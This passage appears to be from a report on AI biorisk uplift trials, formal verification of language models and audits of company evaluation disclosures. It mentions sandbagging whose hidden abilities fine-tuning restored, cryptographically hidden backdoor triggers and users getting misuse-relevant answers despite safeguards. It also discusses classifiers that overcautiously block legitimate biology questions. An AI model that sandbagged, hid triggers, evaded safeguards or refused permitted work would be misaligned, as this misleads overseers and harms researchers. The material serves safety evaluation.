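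Five beginners in the internet-only group completed all three tasks in eight weeks without any AI, so inexperience doesn't stop everyone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people in which both groups did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks and the model made no visible difference. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of hands-on experience, because the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills.

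### Why models helped more at a computer

A trial without laboratory work found a much larger effect for models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology questions and computer tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval does not overlap with the laboratory trial's, which ends just below 2.63.

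Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four test sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that the beginners had become as capable as experts. Most of the question sets also had just ten participants, who alternated between working with and without models.

The gap between the two trials has several possible explanations. One is that text can't teach hands-on skill, which fits the finding that both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another is that people used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and in Zhang's trial the models often did better alone than when beginners used them. But laboratory participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use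 alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The third explanation is that the models' advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent errors, including recommendations of the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The laboratory result is therefore weak evidence about current models if bad advice was the main obstacle, but much stronger evidence if the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. The conversations show that bad advice was a serious problem, but only another trial can show how many more people would succeed with better advice.

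### The May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4 before the laboratory trial began. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic had run its own trial on paper, in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, all of which contained critical failures. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the group with only the internet, 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

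Opus 4 raised the average score 2.53-fold. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Although 2.53 is below both figures, the company judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The size of the groups supports that judgement. Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the 13% is the spread between individual participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.8 to 3.6, with 2.8 well inside it. If the 13% is instead the uncertainty of the averages, the interval is wider.

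The trial also had no way to reach the upper mark, the level that Anthropic associated with significant added risk. With the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans from every Opus 4 user would have produced a ratio of only 4. The trial could still have supported a claim that the model was safe.

Other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous capability, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern and slightly below the company's previous models.

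Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with those safeguards, while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow class of answers about such weapons, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. The company said it might relax the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In its report on the decision, Anthropic said it also wanted practice with the safeguards because it expected to have to refine them through use.

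### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic was still uncertain nine months later, in February 2026. It wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But the tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either, and the company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported the large laboratory trial in the hope of better evidence, but it found those results ambiguous too.

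The zone exists because the quick tests measure knowledge, which a model needs to give dangerous help but which is not enough on its own. Once models passed these tests, the remaining uncertainty was about people, laboratories and materials, and no set of questions could resolve it.

Anthropic continued to apply safeguards despite the ambiguity. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince rivals and governments to act together, but admitting that it didn't know whether a model had crossed one made, in its words, "a weak external case" for joint action.

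### Trials with trained biologists

By 2026 Anthropic was using most of its trials to examine a higher threshold, whether a model could help skilled teams develop new kinds of weapons, and had changed the participants to match. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

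| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8 failures per protocol, but even the best protocol had two, so the average was clearly above that level. The trial is less useful for comparing models. The biologists did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but part of the gap may have arisen because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and differences between so few people could account for the rest. In a second trial, ten biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario, and graders found none that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

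In June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with a defensive task, protecting a crop from an invented disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on three teams and a general microbiologist on three others. Anthropic reports that two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams, and calls this the strongest single sign that the model might be near the higher threshold. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

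However, six teams are very few. Even if specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No group worked without the model, so the time saved is also only an estimate. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both results are consistent with the model making up for much of the expertise that generalists lack, but neither exercise can measure how much.

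The September report on Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model may have crossed the lower threshold but hasn't crossed the higher one. Anthropic calls its automated biology tests "necessary but not sufficient" for that decision and relies heavily on the judgement of people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, presented plans too optimistically and missed how errors compound. Anthropic suspects that these faults were somewhat worse in the version they used, which had no refusal training. That would make the model look safer than it is, so Anthropic is modestly less confident in its conclusion.

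### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI faced the same problem in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs programs for its user. It treated the product as having High capability in biology and added safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for its first level of concern about such weapons, and released the model with additional safeguards. All three companies responded to uncertainty by strengthening protections rather than withholding the model.

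The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one trial with human participants from Anthropic and none from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's trial measured something closer to the threat than the other companies' evidence did, but with 8 to 10 people per group, it didn't settle the question of biological risk either. Anthropic took much the same precautions as the others.

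OpenAI has since added tests of whether a model can do science itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three: predicting the results of 21 unpublished experiments, developing new methods for computational biology, and carrying out laboratory work in simulation. These tests are relevant if models increasingly direct automated laboratories, but they don't measure what a beginner could do with a chatbot.

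### What precaution costs

Biology safeguards can also block people with good reasons to ask. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that its classifiers would sometimes stop legitimate questions and would moderately increase computing costs. Later models had broader restrictions. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed many biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the range of these questions as "sometimes comically" broad. A vaccine researcher may get a worse answer because the question resembles one from an attacker.

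The earlier rule for weighing errors shows why companies still choose precaution. If a missed danger is 100 times as harmful as unnecessary safeguards, safeguards that would prevent all of the harm are worth having once the probability of danger is above about 1%. If they would prevent only half of it, the threshold is about 2%. Anthropic's trials of Opus 4 were too small to put the probability below either threshold. By the same reasoning, a restriction is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the burden it places on legitimate users.

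It is also uncertain how much harm the safeguards prevent. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse despite the models' safeguards. Few participants used Opus 4, so the figure mostly describes older protections, and it reflects what the participants thought they had obtained. Still, it shows why a company can't assume that its safeguards work just because it has turned them on.

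If a company applies safeguards to every new model as a precaution because it can't rule out that the model has reached the lower threshold, further tests of that threshold no longer affect whether it applies them. The tests could still show that a restriction is unnecessary, but if the company never relaxes its safeguards after reassuring results, the tests have no effect and users still bear the restrictions.

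### Results that arrive after the next model

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. According to METR, four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial of this kind cannot inform the first release decision. Anthropic cited the delay as one reason its evidence remained ambiguous.

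METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what scores on the quick tests mean. If a trial found that a model with a certain score gave participants little added help, companies could judge new models against that score until the next trial. This works only if the relation between scores and help stays stable. The 2025 results give reason to doubt that it does, because a model that outscored most virologists still misled beginners.

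Some of a trial's findings remain useful after its models are outdated. For example, the success rate of people without AI changes slowly, and experts disagreed widely about it before 2025. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks, far above the actual rates. Later trials can also reuse the tasks, the staff's experience and much of the preparation. METR puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since four people worked on it for more than a year. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place, and researchers could recruit new people continuously as new models appear.

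METR's other answer to the delay is to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Companies could also decide in advance which results would make them act. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold effect in a repeated trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a judgement about a very rare event, but companies can use it to plan before they know the result.

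Releasing a model before a trial finishes is tolerable only if the company can correct a mistake. It can tighten the filters on a model it runs on its own computers, and a few months of slightly higher risk may be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. METR's proposal therefore doesn't cover releases a company can't reverse, such as downloadable weights. For those, the trial would have to finish before release, even if a stronger model appeared in the meantime.

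## Mathematical proofs and certified bounds

All the evidence so far comes from samples of prompts, attempts, networks or people. A mathematical proof can cover every case in a defined set, however rare. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) contrasts a test, which checks one input, with formal verification, which proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region. For an image classifier, the region might be all pictures that differ only slightly from one photo of a stop sign. The verifier searches that region for a picture the network mislabels. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the network labels every picture in the region correctly.

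Most practical verifiers calculate ranges. Suppose two inputs, x and y, each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes x + y and x − y and then adds the results. The sum is 2x, so it must lie between −2 and 2. A verifier that records only the range of each intermediate value calculates that both lie between −2 and 2, and therefore that their sum lies between −4 and 4. This range is correct but twice as wide as necessary, and the excess grows with every layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for parts of their test networks, the final bounds barely changed at two layers, but they were off by a few units at four layers and by more than 700 at six. A verifier of this kind never certifies a false property, but it often can't determine whether a property holds. Exact methods split the input region into smaller pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

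Language models have far too many possible inputs to check one at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to a model's answers would, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. A feasible proof therefore needs a set of prompts with a simple structure, or knowledge of how the model works internally.

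### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing AI systems around mathematical proofs of safety. The approach has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a guaranteed limit on the probability that it doesn't. Both guarantees assume that the world model is right.

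For an AI system that controls a greenhouse, the world model would describe how heaters, vents and weather change the temperature. The specification might require the temperature to stay below 40°C, and the verifier would have to show that no command the system can give would break this limit in any weather the model allows. Without a world model, an engineer could prove that the system never turns the heater above level three, but could not prove that the plants would survive.

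Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, automated red-teaming is at level 4, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. They rank tests so low partly because a model could contain a planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. Testers could then try prompts for years without finding the one that sets off the dangerous behaviour.

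Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. The last argument is the weakest, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a verifier needs a model that covers every such plan.

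Small modelling errors also add up over time. If a world model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees real-world safety with a probability of only about 37%.

### What has been built since 2024

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024. It set out to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a verified "gatekeeper".

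Both plans have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that general models had improved so fast that the programme no longer needed to fund specialised ones. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved to tools for writing and checking proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited proposals until July for "the most ambitious, security-critical systems we can verify today".

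The plan lists many possible applications, including cryptographic software, power grids and medical devices, but not a general-purpose AI model. Its main precedent is a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that produced formally verified software components. These components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Verified world models for general agents are further away. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents them as a vision, although it cites early results, such as learned world models with measurable error.

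### A proof about every input to a small model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed what a proof about a whole transformer, the type of network behind language models, involves. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

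Trying every input is itself a proof, but it took about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion). To find a shorter one, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. A model attends much more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most. This let them prove that a model handles a mixed input correctly if it handles certain simpler ones. To cover the input 7, 12, 50, 31, for example, they needed only inputs with the same largest and last numbers and the remaining places filled with all 7s or all 12s.

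| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the model's internal calculations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. But the error rate matters more for safety, and the second proof shows only that it is at most 4.7%, almost sixty times the true rate of 0.08%. A random test of 520 inputs would have about a 66% chance of finding no errors, and that result would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.57%. Sampling therefore takes less computation and can give a tighter bound when the goal is to estimate an average over a known set of inputs. The proof's advantage is that its bound is certain, while a sampled bound can be wrong if the sample happens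 to be unrepresentative.

Longer chains of calculation are harder to bound. Wherever Gross and colleagues couldn't explain part of a model, they had to assume that its small errors combined in the worst way. In one case the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice, which would make it hard to extend the method to models with many layers.

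*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the method can also be used to grade explanations of how a model works, since a better explanation leads to a shorter proof or a tighter bound.

### A guaranteed minimum for harmful answers

Proofs about larger language models cover much less, often a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The bound is "sound", meaning it is never higher than the true probability.

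The method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The model assigns an exact probability to each branch, so if a search finds one harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another with 1 in 5,000, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least 1.2 in 1,000. To find harmful branches sooner, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless answers, much as the steering method for estimating rare behaviours does. If this comparison guides the search poorly, the search only becomes less efficient, because every harmful branch it finds still counts at its true probability.

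The experiments tested the method on Phi-4 and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each experiment used one prompt and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting, and usually defined harm by a list of keywords. Covering several settings took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor. In most cases, ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer, while the new method proved that the probability of one was above zero.

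However, the bounds were extremely loose. In two experiments, sampling found harmful answers at rates between 2% and 10%, but the guaranteed lower bound was always below 1 in 100 million. In the case with a 10% rate, a standard confidence interval gave a lower bound of 2.7%, while the guaranteed lower bound was less than 1 in a quadrillion.

A company hoping to release a model has a harder task because it needs an upper bound on how often the model gives harmful answers. A guaranteed minimum can show that a model sometimes gives harmful answers, but it can't show that such answers are rare. For upper bounds, Nazeri and colleagues rely on confidence intervals. When sampling found no harmful answers, the upper limits of these intervals still ranged from about 4% to 28% because the samples were small.

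### Bounds from both sides

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, search a similar tree but also calculate an upper bound. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks each finished one against a rule. Suppose the finished answers that obey the rule have a total probability of 70%, those that break it have 5%, and the remaining 25% is unresolved. The probability that the model obeys the rule is then between 70% and 95%. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no program that extends one answer at a time can resolve every answer above a given probability in fewer steps than theirs.

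The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, is also the largest model in any work described here. Each prompt took about two minutes in the tests for insecure code and toxic language, and replies were limited to 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two.

This study counts a prompt as safe if at least 90% of replies to it obey the rule, so the model could still break the rule up to one time in ten. Even by that lenient standard, the program certified only 25 of 300 coding prompts as safe for Llama-3.3-70B. It certified 155 as risky and could not classify the other 120. In the toxicity test, an average of about 22% of the probability remained unresolved for that model. Proving that a model breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 replies would require reducing the unresolved share to below 0.01%.

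Wadhwa and colleagues report that their program certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the sampling method had to add up the exact probabilities of the distinct replies it drew, which is a very slow way to reach a conclusion. The same budget of 2,500 steps is enough to generate about 78 full replies, and if most of those were toxic, an ordinary statistical test would quickly show that the prompt was risky.

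Reply length is a more serious barrier than model size. Suppose that a model assigns a 90% probability to the most likely next token at every step. The reply made of those tokens has a probability of 3.4% if it is 32 tokens long, but less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ if it is 1,000 tokens long. The program would have to examine an impossibly large number of long replies before their probabilities added up to a useful total. Harm is easier to prove than safety, because a forbidden word near the start can show that every continuation is harmful, while a reply counts as safe only once it is complete.

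Models that reason before they answer create the same difficulty. For these models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled written chains of reasoning and calculated guaranteed bounds only for the answer that followed each one. They also sampled prompts to estimate how many in a larger set were risky. Their guarantees about single prompts are exact, but any claim about a model's reasoning or a wider set of prompts is statistical.

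### Small changes to one input

Other proofs cover more than one input, but only if the inputs are almost identical. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. They asked whether a head keeps attending most to the same word when every number representing the input changes slightly.

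On GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues could certify that a head was stable in 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per sample. An intensive search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the method probably failed to certify many stable heads. For deeper layers, the results also depend on an error term that they estimated by sampling and then enlarged as a precaution.

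The changes were about 3% to 7% of the size needed to turn one word into the most similar other word, so a certificate of this kind doesn't cover even one alternative wording of the prompt.

| Work | Largest model (parameters) | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,300 | Average accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs |
| Zhang and colleagues | 355 million | Where an attention head looks, for tiny changes to one input |
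| Nazeri and colleagues | 14 billion | Minimum chance of a harmful answer to one prompt |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 70 billion | Chance that a short reply to one prompt obeys a rule |

The larger models are in this table only because the guarantees about them cover so few inputs. None of these methods comes close to covering every prompt an attacker could write.

### Why "cannot help build a weapon" is hard to specify

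The main obstacle, which faster verifiers would not remove, is that a proof needs an exact definition of what it rules out, and nobody has agreed on a formal definition of helping someone build a weapon. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They rely on checks from existing benchmarks, such as a program that scores toxic language, and their guarantees hold only relative to those checks. If a check misses half of all harmful answers, a valid proof will still certify a model that gives the missed ones. Wadhwa and colleagues reply, correctly, that ordinary tests depend on the same checks, but a reader may trust the word "proved" more than a test score, even though the same mistake can affect both.

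Harm also depends on what people do with an answer. The same advice on keeping cells alive could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and someone could assemble a dangerous plan from several answers that are harmless on their own. So a proof that a model never writes certain words would not rule out harm from what it does write.

A proof about consequences would require a world model that includes what the AI model's users know, what equipment they have and how much the advice improves their chances. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners was meant to measure part of this, but its results didn't rule out that the AI models doubled the success rate. Any proof would have to use such uncertain measurements as assumptions.

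Dalrymple and colleagues discuss ways around the problem, each with its own difficulty. A specification could require the model never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read the model's beliefs. Researchers could learn a specification from human judgements, but the result might be as hard to understand as the model itself. A strict specification might forbid the model from discussing a whole field, which would be easier to define but would block legitimate researchers even more than today's filters do.

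A rule-out argument also has to cover what a model could do, not only how it usually responds. A proof about one set of weights doesn't cover the model after further training, and a limit on what the model writes without tools doesn't show what it could do with them.

### Rules that a program can check

Some useful properties are much easier to define. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that no one can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a synthesiser would protect against a biological weapon without anyone having to define harmful advice, because it would check each sequence before making it. This protection would still depend on a complete list of dangerous sequences, and an attacker could look for a machine without the check.

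A rule can specify which software an AI agent may call and in what order. For example, a shop might require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. A separate program can inspect every call and block any refund attempted before that confirmation. Engineers then need to verify only that program, which is far smaller than the model, and the guarantee holds even if the model is trying to break the rule.

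*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems of this kind. In tests based on shops and airlines, Agent-C followed every rule about the order of actions. AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases with coding agents, which is a good test result but not a proof.

Such rules could prevent some of the failures described earlier. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access, which a verified barrier between the test machines and the internet would have blocked if someone had installed it in the right place. A rule about software calls would not help when the harm comes through a permitted action, such as when an agent that is allowed to send email sends bad advice.

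### Combining guarantees for several layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the information needed becomes available at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if residents need it. Before the robot moves, a first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. A second layer checks the surroundings and cancels the visit to room 15 because a medical procedure is under way there. While the robot drives, a third layer controls its speed and keeps it away from people.

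Each of the three layers guarantees a result with a stated probability if its assumptions hold, and that result supplies the next layer's assumptions. The probabilities multiply, so if each guarantee holds 99% of the time given that the earlier ones hold, the whole system is safe about 97% of the time. The system is no safer than its weakest layer, because each layer guards against a different failure and all three must work. Refusals and misuse classifiers, by contrast, can back each other up because they guard against the same failure.

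The contracts show which assumptions the system depends on, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues stress that their guarantees are probabilistic, not proofs. They list two unsolved problems that also affect sampled tests: an agent's successive actions are not independent, and conditions change after release. Translating a person's informal wishes into rules a program can check is also unsolved.

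The approach is better suited to controlling robots than to preventing the misuse of chatbots. When a chatbot advises someone who wants to cause harm, that person carries out the last step, and no layer of the system controls what they do.

### What AI-written proofs make easier

AI systems now write very large computer-checked proofs, which gives advocates a strong reply to the objection that formal proof is too laborious. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, well-tested program called a kernel checks every step and rejects any proof that contains a mistake. Dalrymple told ARIA that requiring a proof also makes cheating harder, because the AI must prove that its code is correct in all cases, not just the ones a test includes.

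AI agents make it much easier to find proofs about ordinary software. Ammann notes that the work used to grow so quickly with the size of a system that verification was practical only for small components. If AI agents do that work, companies could verify more of the software that isolates a model during tests, controls its tools or protects its weights. Proofs about these safeguards would support a claim that the company can contain a capable model, but not a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

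AI may also help with proofs about neural networks by finding structure in a large model that people have missed, as Gross and colleagues did by hand for a very small one. But it can't find a short proof where none exists, and even a very capable AI can't list every long reply a model might write.

AI helps least with definitions and assumptions. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI can help here too, by criticising a proposed specification or finding cases where two versions differ. That would catch mistakes, but it wouldn't settle which answers about biology are too dangerous to give. If the same AI wrote both the specification and the proof, the kernel would check only whether the proof was valid, so a person would still have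 to check whether the specification permitted something dangerous.

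## Structured safety arguments and audits of published evaluations

No proof yet covers everything a frontier model might do, so a company that wants to release one has to base its safety argument on a combination of tests, expert judgement and safeguards. Outsiders see that argument mainly in published reports. Since mid-2025, several groups of researchers have audited these reports, the policies behind them and companies' responses to outside testers.

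### Results without reasons

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined whether the biology and hacking results that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by June 2025 supported the companies' conclusions. The results mostly didn't, because the companies rarely explained how they got from a score to a conclusion.

OpenAI, for example, reported four biology tests for o3. The model matched or beat experts on three, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, meaning that strong models' scores were becoming too high to tell the models apart. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help. It may have been right, since the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit on its main outcome. But OpenAI did not explain how such high scores fit its conclusion,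 or say what result would have changed it.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but didn't say which tests it based this on. In its report on an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark was no longer valid for ruling out danger. The next report used the same benchmark and said that the new models were below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier warning.

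Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the model's predecessor. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of automated AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic check. These examples show that a reported score can be far too low, but not how often that happens.

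### Policies without a stated limit on risk

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

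| Part of the policy | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another's practices. They have the fewest good practices to copy in risk analysis, which covers thresholds and what test results mean. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company doesn't state a limit, nobody can tell whether an upper confidence bound of 0.57% on the rate of some dangerous behaviour is low enough.

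Internal checks were also weak. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do, and depend partly on the graders' judgement. A careful company with a vague policy would score badly. Some policies, including Anthropic's, have changed since they were scored.

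### Missing denominators

Kaur searched nine public disclosures for the numbers a reader would need to calculate a confidence bound. In this preliminary check, only one result across all nine was reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many were harmful. The share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users would experience, could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

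Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting each null result. The company would state what counts as one trial, how often the same procedure succeeds on a positive control, and the strongest claim the test can support. If it suspects that a danger is too rare for sampling to rule out, it would have to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur thinks companies already know most of this and would only need to publish it, though the success rate on a positive control takes extra testing if nobody has measured it.

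### What outside testers get to see

Independent testers can check a company's claims only if they have enough time and access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, used public reports and earlier research to describe three levels of access to a model:

- **Black-box:** testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
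- **Grey-box:** testers can also see some internal data, such as the probability of each token, and train the model further on their own examples.
- **White-box:** testers can examine and change all of the model's internal activity.

Outside testers usually get black-box access, often for days rather than weeks. They had about a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with only black-box access can't train the model further, which is the method that restored the hidden abilities in AISI's sandbagging contest. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside testers had white-box access to a closed commercial model.

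Testers also need information from the company, such as which tools the released model will have, what the company found in its own tests, and how its filters work. When METR tested one OpenAI model, OpenAI confirmed only that METR's findings didn't contradict its own. This confirmation is useful, but METR couldn't check it.

Companies have reason to be careful about the access they give testers, since a tester who can train the model or study its filters learns things that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts. They relied on published descriptions of testers' access, so some private arrangements may allow more.

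### What companies do with outside findings

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues traced what companies did after outsiders found a problem. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could be a safety hazard under the companies' own policies, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

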